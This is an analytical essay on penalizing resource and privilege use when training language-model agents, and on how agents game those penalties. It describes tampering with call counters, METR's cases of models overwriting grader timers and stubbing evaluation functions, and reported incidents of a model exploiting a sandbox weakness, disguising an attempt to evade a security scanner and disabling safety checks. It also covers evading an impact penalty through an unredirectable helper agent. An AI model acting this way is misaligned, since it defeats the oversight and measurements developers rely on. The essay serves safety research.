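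GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, which can reverse the result. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group complete the task, four of them ask, and the checks catch 10% of unapproved actions. In about two thirds of such groups, the checks catch nothing. The rewards then differ only by the 0.05 penalty for asking, but the division magnifies this difference and gives every rollout that asked an advantage of −1. When the checks catch one rollout, those that asked get only about +0.29. On average, training discourages asking even though asking earns more reward. In this example, the checks would have to catch about 27% of unapproved actions for GRPO to encourage asking. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, keeps the break-even rate at 6.7%.

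### When the person may refuse

A person who reviews requests properly will refuse some of them, which makes asking less attractive. Let $\rho$ be the probability of refusal and $W$ the reward the agent can still earn after one, for instance by finding a narrower repair. Asking now pays only if

$$c + \rho\,(V - W) < qF$$

With $V = 1$, $W = 0$, the earlier price and penalty, and a 10% detection rate, asking is worthwhile only if the person refuses fewer than 2.5% of requests.

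*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) provides realistic refusal rates for people judging legitimate and unsafe requests with different kinds of prompt. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the legitimate ones. With a prompt that focused on consequences, they approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests and 85.8% of the legitimate ones. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and it is unclear whether organizing it around consequences helped further. The last column below applies the inequality to these rates.

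| Kind of request | Prompt | Refused | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Conventional | 8.3% | 18% |
| Legitimate | Consequence-focused | 14.2% | 26% |
| Unsafe | Conventional | 45.0% | 67% |
| Unsafe | Consequence-focused | 75.8% | Over 100% |

Better review therefore weakens the incentive to ask, especially for requests that people ought to refuse. With the consequence-focused prompt, a reward-maximizing agent would go ahead with an unsafe action rather than request permission, even if detection were certain. To prevent this, the developer would need a penalty above about 0.81, or software that blocks the action until somebody approves it. The calculation assumes that the agent can predict how likely a refusal is, which a real agent would do only roughly.

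Rewarding the agent for stopping after a refusal also helps, because it raises $W$. At $W = 0.5$, the detection rate needed for legitimate requests with the consequence-focused prompt falls from 26% to 16%. But if the reward is too large, the agent can gain reward by making requests it expects the person to refuse. On a task it would complete 30% of the time, making an outrageous request and stopping after the refusal would earn 0.45, while an honest attempt would earn 0.30.

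### How little of this anyone has trained

Researchers have published very little on training agents to ask permission. Tu and Tu come closest, with a reward of 0.10 for correctly handing a task to a person, but they did not isolate the reward's effect. Yang and colleagues trained agents to try narrower tools before broader ones, but did not train them to ask before using a broader one.

Other recent work on authorization does not change the agent's training reward. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) stores lessons about what a user did and did not authorize, and retrieves them for later tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies people supervising an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's stated goals.

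Nobody appears to have tested the derived enforcement condition on a language-model agent. A direct test would train the same agent with several penalties for requesting permission and several detection rates. It would count unapproved actions separately from requests, because a fall in requests could mean either that the agent needs less access or that it now takes access without asking.

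## Whether agents learn to game the measurement

A fall in permission requests, or in any other penalized quantity, can be misleading. The penalty applies to a number that software records, such as a count of calls, and that number can fall while the agent uses as much of the resource as before.

### Four ways a measured cost can fall

The agent repairing the crashing service, with a penalty on each call, could lower its penalty in several ways. It could stop reading the same log twice, which is a real saving. It could make fewer calls but write several thousand more tokens of reasoning, which shifts its usage to a resource that carries no penalty. It could exploit the definition of a call by putting ten commands into one script that the counter records as a single call. Or it could tamper with the counter by editing the file that stores its total.

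| Why the measured cost fell | How a developer can test for it |
|---|---|
| Real saving | On the same tasks, success holds up and no other resource rises |
| Shift to an unpenalized resource | A second meter, which does not enter the reward, rises |
| Exploited definition | The saving disappears when the developer rescores the same rollouts with a different definition |
| Tampering | The total disagrees with a log that the agent cannot reach |

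All four tests need a comparison at the same success rate, since an agent that gives up also uses less.

NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "reward hacking" for models that converge on unintended solutions with a high reward. Tampering with the measurement and exploiting its definition clearly fit that description. Shifting use from one resource to another might not, because the developer may have been happy with that trade.

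### Packing more into each step

The step budgets that Lamb and colleagues used show how an agent economizes on whatever the budget counts. In AppWorld, a step is one block of code, however many API calls it contains. With a budget of 15 steps, the agent trained on task success alone made 1.03 calls per step, while agents trained with three of the budget-dependent rewards, Sigmoid-Gate, Gate and Dual, made 1.63, 1.73 and 1.76. Over 15 full steps, 1.03 calls per step comes to about 15 calls, and 1.76 comes to about 26. The budget-trained agents also made more calls per step when the budget was tighter, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32.

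This was not cheating, because the prompt included the rule that a whole block counts as one step and advice to batch independent calls. But the agent trained on task success had the same prompt, so the advice alone cannot explain the difference.

The penalty probably had a smaller effect than these figures suggest. The untrained model already made 1.45 calls per step at this budget, so part of the gap exists because training on success alone reduced batching. The averages also cover only rollouts that finished within budget. The success-only agent finishes within 15 steps in about one attempt in ten, presumably on tasks that need few calls, so the two averages come from different mixes of tasks.

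Batching is a real saving if the developer penalized steps to reduce the rounds of waiting for the model. If the penalty was meant to reduce the load on the apps, batching helps only if total calls per task also fall, which can't be determined from calls per step.

Batching also removes the agent's chance to look at one result before taking the next action, a loss that none of the budgets count. Agents in AppWorld were prompted to write small chunks of code and to check that everything works before any irreversible change. In one training rollout, an agent with two steps left decided to batch several delete calls into a single step. In BabyAI, an agent with a budget of seven turns sent all seven moves to a door as one block, without seeing anything between them, and finished the task in four turns. That does no harm on a simulated grid, but on a live service, an error in the first deletion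 could carry through to the rest before anyone saw it.

Changing what counts closes some of these gaps and opens others:

| Budget | What counts | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Blocks of code | Extra calls within a block, reasoning |
| API calls | Every call the environment executes, including documentation lookups | Reasoning, plain code, extra turns |
| Tokens | Reasoning and code | The task description and the environment's replies |

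Under the API-call budget, a loop that makes forty calls in one block uses forty units, so an agent can't reduce its usage by scripting the calls. Reasoning doesn't count toward this budget, though Lamb and colleagues limited how much of it the agents could do (768 tokens for the larger model). The token budget counts both reasoning and code comments, so an agent gains nothing by moving its reasoning into comments, as it would if the penalty covered only reasoning tokens.

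Any token penalty could also make reasoning harder to read, since explanatory words use tokens and readability isn't rewarded. This is a deduction from the incentive, not a finding. A developer who relies on reading an agent's reasoning could test for this effect by asking reviewers to predict the agent's next action from its reasoning, before and after training.

### What happens to the resource nobody counts

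Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyze a model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so at the limit of what is feasible, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

If the machine's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective provably ends at its lowest value. If one were higher, the machine could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to improve something the objective includes, so the state would not be final.

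For example, suppose an agent can do a job in few steps if it plans each one at length, or in many steps with little planning. The job requires the number of steps times the number of tokens, in thousands, to be at least 20. The developer's real cost is the sum of these two numbers, but the penalty covers only steps, and the environment allows at most 20,000 tokens.

| Steps (penalized) | Thousands of tokens (free) | Real cost |
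|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 20 | 21 |

The measured cost falls in every row. The real cost falls at first, returns to its starting value at two steps and is far higher at one step, where the agent uses all the tokens it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern of early gain and later loss in an example of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two the objective included, the person's total utility eventually dropped below its starting value.

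Their second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For any given level, the feasible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Then, however bad an outcome the developer names, optimization ends in a worse one if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the example, the damage stops at 21 because the agent can only take whole steps. If it could divide its steps indefinitely, a looser token limit would always allow a worse result.

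Real training is less extreme than this model in two respects. The theorems assume that the machine optimizes its objective completely, which a few hundred updates will not achieve, and they describe an agent that has no waste left to cut. In practice, agents start with many needless calls, and dropping one saves both steps and tokens. A new penalty should therefore mostly produce real savings at first, but the agent becomes more likely to shift its use to other resources as the waste runs out or the weight rises. A developer who checks those resources only early in training could miss the shift.

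### Loopholes in two privilege rewards

Two of the rewards for using privileges sparingly contain loopholes. The explanation below is deduced from the published formulas, not from observed behavior.

Tu and Tu penalize mainly the highest authority rating in a rollout, plus a capped charge per step. To see the effect, assign invented numbers to the two parts. Let the first administrator-level command add 0.75 to the excess-authority term $P$ through the maximum, and let each such command add another 0.05 until those charges total 0.20. With the published weights of 0.20 on $P$ and 0.60 on success, and ignoring the small penalty for long sequences, the incentives are:

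| Administrator-level command | Reward lost | Gain in success that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.16 | More than 27 points |
| Second, third and fourth | 0.01 each | More than 1.7 points each |
| Fifth and later | 0 | Any gain |

The agent has a strong reason to avoid the first command but almost none to avoid later ones. If a task legitimately needs administrator rights for one command, even the first command carries no penalty, because the envelope then covers that level for the whole rollout.

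Tu and Tu's checks against unrequested changes and forbidden reads narrow this loophole, leaving mostly needless use that has no trace in the final state, such as a broad temporary change that the agent later reverses. Counting administrator-level commands, without including the count in the reward, would show whether such use grows during training.

Yang and colleagues' ranking reward has a different loophole. An agent that uses a risk tool receives 0.3 instead of −1 if it has first called every standard tool, whether or not those calls were serious attempts. The simulator's replies are preset, and in two of the published transcripts the tools return their usual messages even though the agent's calls contain no arguments.

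Three empty calls would therefore raise the reward for using a risk tool by 1.3, nearly twice the 0.7 an agent gains by going on to solve the task with standard tools. A fully trained agent would not benefit from this trick in the training environment, where retrying a standard tool earns more. But if a real outage lasted longer, an agent that had learned the habit might call each narrow tool once just to register an attempt, then take administrator rights.

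ToolPrivBench's usual measure would not flag that behavior because it excludes delayed escalation. To fix this, a developer could count an attempt only if its arguments would have completed the task, and treat escalation as justified only if an error shows that the tool cannot complete it. That would require a validity check for every tool.

### An exploit that training did find

In one experiment, the agent did exploit a definition, though it was the definition of a bonus, not a penalty. In *Learning When to Use Tools*, a student project at Stanford University, Srinivasan trained a network of about 6,000 parameters to choose between thinking, using a calculator, looking up a fact and answering. Each task allowed at most ten steps. One version of the reward added 0.1 for every tool call of the right type for the task and subtracted 0.01 per step.

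Each repeat of a correct call therefore added 0.09, even if the agent already had the result. The trained agent made 8.1 calls per task, although an average of 1.3 was enough for perfect accuracy. It still answered 98% of tasks correctly, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the unnecessary calls.

Srinivasan also tracked the rate of unnecessary calls, which was zero for this agent, presumably because that metric, like the bonus, treated only calls of the wrong type as unnecessary. A second metric is of little use for detecting gaming if it shares the reward's definition, but here the total number of calls revealed the problem.

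A penalty of 0.05 per call worked as intended in the same environment. The agent made 1.00 calls per task, down from 1.32 when only correct answers were rewarded, and accuracy fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. But this was an easy test for a penalty. The environment itself counted the calls, and the "thinking" action did nothing, so the agent could not avoid the penalty by doing the work elsewhere. A language-model agent that can write code has many ways to shift work out of the counted calls.

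### Changing the timer or the scorer

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organization METR, documents tampering by much larger systems. Models from several developers exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task instead of solving it. The models could recognize that users did not want this, and they disavowed such strategies when asked. A developer therefore learns little from asking a model whether it would tamper.

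In one task, models had to make a kernel, a low-level routine, run faster. METR found reward hacking in 6 of 24 runs, where the model either overwrote the grader's timer or copied the grader's answer. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 45%. In another task, the model was supposed to build a system that solves programming problems. It replaced the evaluation function with a stub that reported success for every problem, then submitted a trivial program and got a perfect score.

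None of these examples penalized an agent for the resources it used. The timer case comes closest, because time is a resource and the model altered the timer. But the timer measured how long the routine took, not how long the agent took, and the result was a test score rather than a training reward. The cases are good evidence that models will sometimes alter a measurement when they can and it determines their score. They are much weaker evidence that a small deduction per call would be enough to prompt this.

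A small penalty weight does not reliably protect against tampering either. If eight rollouts all succeed with ten calls each and one resets its call counter to zero, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of about +2.65 at almost any positive weight, because it divides by the spread of rewards. Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, gives it about +0.009 at a weight of 0.001 and +0.875 at a weight of 0.1. With either method, training can reinforce tampering only after some rollout has tried it, so developers have reason to search early rollouts for even a single case.

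### What the remedies cost

The simplest protection against tampering is to keep the meter where the agent cannot write to it. Tu and Tu run the agent's commands in a container without administrator rights, while a separate broker audits every action before and after it runs. They also require the agent to read a file before it gives its final answer, so that it cannot earn the reward for gathering evidence by reading the file afterwards.

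They use fixed rules for these checks instead of a learned judge because, they argue, a learned reward can fit its training data well and still produce a poor policy. The rules take work, since each of their 2,000 tasks has a reference solution, an envelope, evidence requirements, a verifier and examples of wrong behavior. Rules also cover only what the people writing them anticipated.

Penalizing blocked attempts stops an agent from trying commands until one gets through the gate. But the agent also learns from mistaken blocks, and the penalty for a severe block outweighs the reward for finishing the task. If the broker wrongly blocks a command that a repair needs, the agent learns to leave the service down. The agent also gains by finding an equivalent action that the broker does not recognize beforehand, so the audit afterwards is essential.

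Penalizing several resources reduces the incentive to shift between them, and the weights need not be exact. In the two-resource example, the lowest possible real cost is about 8.9, if the agent can use fractions of a step. If the weight on tokens were half its true value relative to steps, the agent would settle at a real cost of about 9.5. At a tenth of the true value, the real cost would be 15.6, which is still better than 21. But each penalty adds another weight to choose, and a meter that enters the reward is no longer an independent check. A developer should keep at least one meter out of the reward and avoid using its readings to choose between training runs, because that selection could also favor runs that game the meter.

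A hard limit works even if the agent has learned nothing, but it has to apply to the resource that the agent shifts towards. Lowering the token limit in the example from 20,000 to 5,000 would stop the agent at four steps and a real cost of 9. A limit on steps would not prevent the shift. Hard limits also end some tasks that were about to succeed, and a tight one would rule out tasks that need more tokens than usual.

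*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes deducting from a refilling budget for as long as an agent holds access rights. An issuer independent of the agent would enforce the ceilings and limit total exposure. The deductions would close the loophole in a maximum over the rollout, because the fortieth minute of administrator rights would use up budget just as the first did. But they could also encourage the agent to rush all its privileged work into one short lease, with less checking between actions, much as the step budget encouraged batching.

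Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell favor revising the objective as optimization proceeds. They show that a person who regularly updates it based on the current allocation of resources can, in theory, gain even under adversarial assumptions. In the example, the developer would penalize steps until the agent reached four, notice that token use had risen from 2,000 to 5,000, and start penalizing tokens as well. This requires someone to know which resources the current reward leaves out and to keep measuring them.

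## Whether a fixed weight still works as rewards and capability grow

A developer who measures every resource correctly can still find that a penalty has stopped working. Suppose a charge of 0.20 for the larger server leads the agent to request one only when traffic has outgrown the machine. A year later, the developer trains a more capable model on longer tasks and leaves the charge at 0.20. The argument that this charge will no longer be enough has four premises:

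1. An agent acquires a resource when the expected gain in task reward exceeds the charge.
2. Longer and more valuable tasks raise the gain, while the charge stays the same.
3. A more capable agent gets more out of each unit of a resource.
4. A more capable agent finds more ways to get a resource without paying the charge.

If all four conditions hold, the expected reward from using the larger server eventually exceeds the penalty for it on nearly every task, so the agent requests it whether or not the task needs it.

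The first premise is exactly true only of a policy that maximizes expected reward, which a few hundred training updates don't produce. It also assumes a reward that trades success against cost, so it fails for the four-level reward that Yang and colleagues used, under which no gain in success can offset early escalation. But it fairly describes where training pushes the agent under the ordinary linear penalty, so the argument depends mostly on the other three premises.

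### Longer and more valuable tasks

Developers usually keep training rewards on a fixed scale. Repairing a bank's software and repairing a hobby site both earn 1, so the reward for success need not grow as tasks become more valuable. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) recommends such a bound for an AI with the utility $u - \mu R$, where $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ measures the AI's impact on the world and $\mu$ is the weight. It bounds $u$ but not $R$, so that no gain at the task, however large, can justify a large impact. With $u$ between 0 and 1 and $\mu$ at 0.1, an impact above 10 is never worthwhile.

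But even if success always earns 1, a longer task can make a resource more useful. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of an error that makes the whole task fail, and the larger server halves that chance.

| Steps in the task | Success without the server | Success with it | Gain | Requested at a charge of 0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 95.1% | 4.7 points | No |
| 50 | 60.5% | 77.8% | 17.3 points | No |
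| 100 | 36.6% | 60.6% | 24.0 points | Yes |
| 200 | 13.4% | 36.7% | 23.3 points | Yes |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 7.5 points | No |

The gain from the request peaks at about 25 points and then falls, because the agent fails the longest tasks with or without it. A penalty above 0.25 would therefore deter the request at every task length.

Per-call and per-token penalties have the opposite problem, because a fixed weight becomes too strong as tasks get longer. At 0.01 per call, a task that takes 150 calls incurs a penalty of 1.5 and earns at most 1, so the agent does better by giving up. The developer might raise the reward for long tasks to 3, which makes them worth attempting again, but the one-off penalty for the server is then only a third as large relative to the reward.

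Rewards can also grow when a developer adds up the rewards for the parts of a long job. Under the reward that Tu and Tu used, excess authority with a penalty term of 1 raises the expected reward if it increases the success rate by more than 33 percentage points. If a job had ten parts worth 0.60 each and the weight stayed at 0.20, an increase of 3.4 points on each part would be enough, because most of that penalty depends on the highest authority reached in the whole rollout and so applies only once.

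### Needing less or gaining more

A more capable agent may use a resource better, but it may also succeed without the resource. The invented figures below show both effects, again with a penalty of 0.20 for using the server.

| Task | Agent | Success without the server | Success with it | Gain | Requested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service leaks memory | Weaker | 50% | 80% | 30 points | Yes |
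| Service leaks memory | Stronger | 92% | 97% | 5 points | No |
| Traffic has outgrown the machine | Weaker | 5% | 15% | 10 points | No |
| Traffic has outgrown the machine | Stronger | 10% | 85% | 75 points | Yes |

With a fixed weight, a more capable agent acquires less of a resource if capability improves its chances of success without the resource more than its chances with it, and acquires more if the reverse is true. Suppose a service keeps running out of memory because of a leak. A weaker agent can't find the leak, so it hides the problem by adding a server with more memory, while a stronger agent finds the leak and no longer needs the server. If the problem is heavy traffic instead, the weaker agent usually misconfigures the larger server and gains little from it, while the stronger agent sets it up properly and so has more reason to acquire it.

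The increase in the traffic example is also what the developer wants, because the service needs the larger machine. So the fact that abler agents acquire more doesn't by itself show that acquisition has stopped being conditional. To show that, the agent would have to acquire more on tasks it could do anyway, and the possible gain on those tasks shrinks as the agent improves. An agent that already succeeds 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points from any resource, so a charge of just over 0.05 removes the incentive, provided the resource doesn't also reduce other charges. On a fixed set of tasks, a fixed charge should therefore eventually become more adequate as the agent improves.

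However, developers change the tasks as agents improve. Suppose a new model makes a tenth as many errors at each step as the agent in the table of task lengths. On a 100-step task, the server adds only 4.6 points, so the agent doesn't request it. On a 1,000-step task, the server adds 23.9 points, so the agent does. If tasks lengthen as fast as agents improve, the same charge deters requests about as much as before.

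### Which differences drive the update

On questions an agent mostly answers correctly, accuracy barely differs between rollouts, so the reward's tool-use term dominates the group-relative advantage, as Sun and colleagues explain in support of their own reward. By this reasoning, the pressure to limit tool use grows as the agent improves. A larger reward for success doesn't weaken that pressure in a group where every rollout succeeds, because they all receive the same increase and it cancels out.

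In groups with both successes and failures, a larger reward for success weakens the effect of the resource penalty. For example, a group might have two successes and two failures, with one of each using 2 units of a resource and the other using 8. At a penalty weight of 0.1 per unit, the two successes' GRPO advantages differ by 1.03 when the reward for success is 1, but by only 0.12 when it is 10.

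The reply therefore works best for an agent that keeps training on tasks it has mastered. Many developers replace those tasks with harder ones, and DAPO discards groups in which every attempt succeeds. Most of the remaining groups contain both successes and failures however capable the agent becomes, so the pressure to economize doesn't increase as expected.

### Cheaper ways around the charge

The premise about uncharged routes is harder to answer. Suppose the agent could avoid the 0.20 charge for the server by finding an idle machine that the meter doesn't cover, and each call carries a charge of 0.01. A weaker agent needs 100 calls to find one, for a total charge of 1.00, so it accepts the server charge or does without. A stronger agent needs 5 calls, for a total charge of 0.05, so it uses the idle machine. Raising the server charge to 0.50 would increase the stronger agent's saving from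 0.15 to 0.45, so a higher weight would strengthen the incentive to use unmetered machines.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, to which the company gave some of its staff limited access. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, the researchers had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish them. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. On another occasion, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to retrieve other systems' private solutions, and the model disguised the attempt to get past the scanner.

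These incidents support the claim that more capable agents find routes that weaker ones miss. They are poor evidence about penalty weights, because OpenAI doesn't say whether training penalized resource use or access, and the incidents have other plausible causes. In the publishing case, the model followed one of two conflicting instructions. An agent may also break a restriction because it has forgotten it, rather than because the reward outweighed a penalty. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long rollouts, and that a model trained to remember them stayed within its instructions for longer.

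### A habit or a price

Once training ends, the agent no longer loses reward for requesting a server. What it learned in training determines whether it still requests one only when the gain in task reward would exceed the penalty.

An agent may have learned a habit in training, such as reading the log before requesting anything. It then wouldn't request more servers just because a user mentioned that the outage costs a million dollars an hour, and growth in the value of deployed tasks would matter little. But a habit may not extend to situations absent from training. Tu and Tu's model stayed restrained on their own test tasks when they removed the least-privilege wording from its prompt, yet it overreached on ToolPrivBench about as often as before training.

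Training may instead have taught the agent something closer to a trade-off, in which it weighs its estimate of how much a resource helps against a learned sense of how much restraint matters. Such an agent could judge an unfamiliar resource sensibly, but it could also take more when the stakes are high. The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained show some of this flexibility, since they adjusted to step budgets they had never seen in training. However, those budgets were limits stated in the prompt, not trade-offs the agents had worked out.

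A capable planner might also reconsider from scratch whether to acquire resources. If it held back because requests lowered its score, it could conclude that deployment has no score, that the larger server would help, and that no rule forbids requesting it. *DelegationBench* (2026), which measures when agents should ask before acting, found that models ask less often in practice than they judge they should. An agent can therefore recognize a limit in the abstract and still not apply it.

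The opposing argument is that the agent usually doesn't see the penalty during training either, because a program computes the reward after the rollout ends. During the rollout, the agent sees a task, some tools and a prompt, as it does in deployment. To reconsider how many resources to acquire, it would have to infer that requests are penalized only in training, and it would have to care about the score for its own sake. This argument is weaker if the training prompt shows a budget or a cost that the deployment prompt omits, because the agent can notice that difference without inferring anything about how it was trained.

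For current agents, the evidence for habits is more direct. Some models kept making image-tool calls after the bonus for them had ended, and the agent in *Spurious Tool Use* searched the web whenever it saw a meaningless tag. Neither seems to have been weighing whether the call was worthwhile. A developer could test for habit by telling the agent that the same repair is now ten times as valuable and counting its requests. The count should rise if the agent weighs costs against value and stay level if it follows a habit. The result might change between model generations, since a model that plans at greater length has more opportunity to weigh costs explicitly.

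### What the theory of power-seeking proves

The idea that capable agents acquire resources whatever their task has a formal version. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state $s$ as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1 - \gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[ V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s) \right]$$

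Here $V^*_R(s, \gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that the best policy for reward function $R$ collects starting from $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The formula leaves out $R(s)$, the current state's reward, because the agent can't control it. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to a dead end has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

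The theorems compare actions by the options they leave open. Suppose one action leaves open a copy of every outcome available after another, plus more. Any reward function can be turned into others by shuffling which states get which rewards. Under some further conditions on the environment, the action with more options is optimal for at least as many of these shuffled versions as the action with fewer. Shutdown is usually a single dead end, so a policy that maximizes long-run average reward avoids it for most of the shuffled versions.

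A small calculation connects this to penalty weights. Suppose the current server allows one outcome and the larger server allows several others, from which the agent picks the best. Each outcome's reward is drawn at random, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 10. The table gives the share of reward functions for which the larger server is better.

| Outcomes the larger server allows | No charge | Charge of 0.20, rewards up to 1 | Charge of 0.20, rewards up to 10 |
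|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 47% | 65% |
| 9 | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| 99 | 99% | 79% | 97% |

The number of outcomes the server allows stands in for capability here. Adding outcomes weakens the charge's effect only up to a point. With rewards of at most 1, the agent still declines the server for at least a fifth of reward functions, however many outcomes the server allows. Raising the rewards tenfold removes most of the charge's effect.

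None of this shows that a particular trained agent will seek resources. Developers choose a specific reward function, not a random shuffle of one. Shuffling a reward that charges for the larger server would move the charge to some other state, so the theorems do not determine what the original reward leads to. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but add that rewards that avoid bad power-seeking may be hard to find. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

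Skeptics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador have argued that fears of power-seeking come from attributing human drives to machines. The theorems are a good answer to that objection because they rely only on the structure of the environment. They are a weaker answer to the objection that trained models are far from optimal. The proofs cover optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent. Turner and colleagues expect the conclusions to extend further but have not shown this. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends some results to policies within a set distance of optimal, but developers have no easy way to measure that distance for a language-model agent.

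Episode length is another reason for caution. The results on shutdown concern average reward over an unlimited future, while Lamb and colleagues ended each AppWorld rollout after 40 or 50 turns, depending on the model. A server that the agent still holds after the last turn adds nothing to its reward, so this kind of training rewards getting resources for the task at hand but not accumulating them. This is less reassuring for longer rollouts, because a resource acquired early has more time to increase the reward.

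### Charging for a change in ability

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a penalty that needs no list of resources. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of unrelated goals:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s, a) = R(s, a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)}$$

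$Q_i(s, a)$ is the most reward the agent could collect under goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Administrator rights would help with almost any goal, so acquiring them would incur a large penalty even if nobody had thought to list them. Unlike a flat penalty, AUP could also respond to capability. If a better agent can do more with a larger server, the server changes its abilities more and the penalty may rise. This is an inference from the formula, and the denominator lowers the penalty when the agent could already do a great deal without the server.

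Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested AUP in small grid worlds, with 30 randomly generated goals and $\lambda$ at 0.67. An agent that planned several steps ahead with a perfect model achieved the best outcome in all five environments. An agent that learned without a model did so in four, but no single weight worked for it in all five. In the fifth, it disabled its off-switch unless $\lambda$ was above 1, and at those weights it never finished a task by reaching the goal, because doing so earned $1 - \lambda$, which is negative.

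*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (AUP) suggests lowering the penalty weight $\lambda$ until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying one that isn't cautious enough. But it also proves that if the task reward is multiplied by some factor, $\lambda$ must be multiplied by the same factor to keep the best policy unchanged, so AUP's weight is as sensitive to growing rewards as any other. Repeating the search for each new model would keep the weight current, but it would no longer be fixed. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) also tuned the weight separately for every penalty and environment it compared. The penalty itself may be easier to scale up. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found that a penalty based on one random goal was enough for an agent to finish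 its task and avoid many side effects.

An agent could get around AUP by acting through a second agent. Suppose the repair agent starts a helper, uses a provisioning tool to give it administrator rights, and programs it to keep the service running and ignore all later instructions. The repair agent's own ability to pursue other goals has barely changed, so its penalty is small, even though a powerful new agent is now running. If the helper obeyed later instructions, the repair agent would have gained ability and the penalty would apply. The penalty is therefore lower for a helper that nobody can redirect, which is the more dangerous kind.

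Simpler meters have a similar gap, because a counter that follows one process misses calls made by any other process it starts. In one of the less serious incidents OpenAI reports, its model launched a nested coding session with safety checks switched off, although it could have done the same work with them on. A developer can close part of this gap by counting everything an agent's helpers use toward the agent's own total, provided the meter can identify the helpers.

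### What frontier models do

If capability made acquisition less conditional, larger models should overreach more. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, tested ten frontier models on this kind of choice in email, online shopping and file management. In one part, the model picks a skill, a written guide to one kind of task with a stated scope, from a library of 20. In the other, it receives a skill and picks the tools for a request. Narrow and broad options can both do the job, and the model doesn't see their privilege levels. Three pairs allow a comparison within a model family:

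| Smaller and larger model | Failed to pick a suitable skill | Picked tools beyond the minimum | Gave no usable tool answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4 | 45.5%, 52.7% | 58.8%, 43.8% | 0.5%, 22.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.3%, 35.5% | 56.0%, 47.2% | 0.8%, 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7%, 41.2% | 61.2%, 47.8% | 0.0%, 1.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that restraint doesn't improve with scale and that the GPT family gets worse in every setting. But their failure rate for tools includes empty and unreadable answers, which GPT-5.4 gave far more often than GPT-5.4-mini. Among usable answers, the two models picked excessive tools at nearly the same rate, 56.7% for GPT-5.4 and 59.1% for GPT-5.4-mini. The larger Claude and Gemini models overreached less than the smaller ones with both tools and skills. Of these results, only GPT-5.4's skill choices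 clearly support the worry that restraint declines with scale.

The absolute rates are still high, though the tool test counts any tool outside the minimum set as excessive, even a harmless one. Failures were most common when a broad tool was more convenient, with rates of 75.0% to 97.8% when it required fewer details from the model than the narrow tools did. This fits the idea that models choose the easiest option, and suggests that a training penalty would have to outweigh convenience as well as any gain in task success.

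Better reasoning doesn't necessarily help an agent judge what it needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 terminal tasks, by asking which files the agent should be able to read, write or execute. Frontier models often omitted permissions the task required and granted ones it didn't. With more reasoning, each model became more consistent in its own kind of error, either too broad or too tight. No fixed penalty weight can correct both errors at once. When models first listed everything the task would use and then audited each entry, success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% in models that had been too tight, and attacks succeeded less often in all of them.

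Agents also overreach when they act instead of choosing from a list. *DelegationBench* cites AuthorizationBench, which has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases and found unauthorized actions in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. Ordinary pressure caused these actions more often than planted instructions did, and agents that asked the user before acting overreached less.

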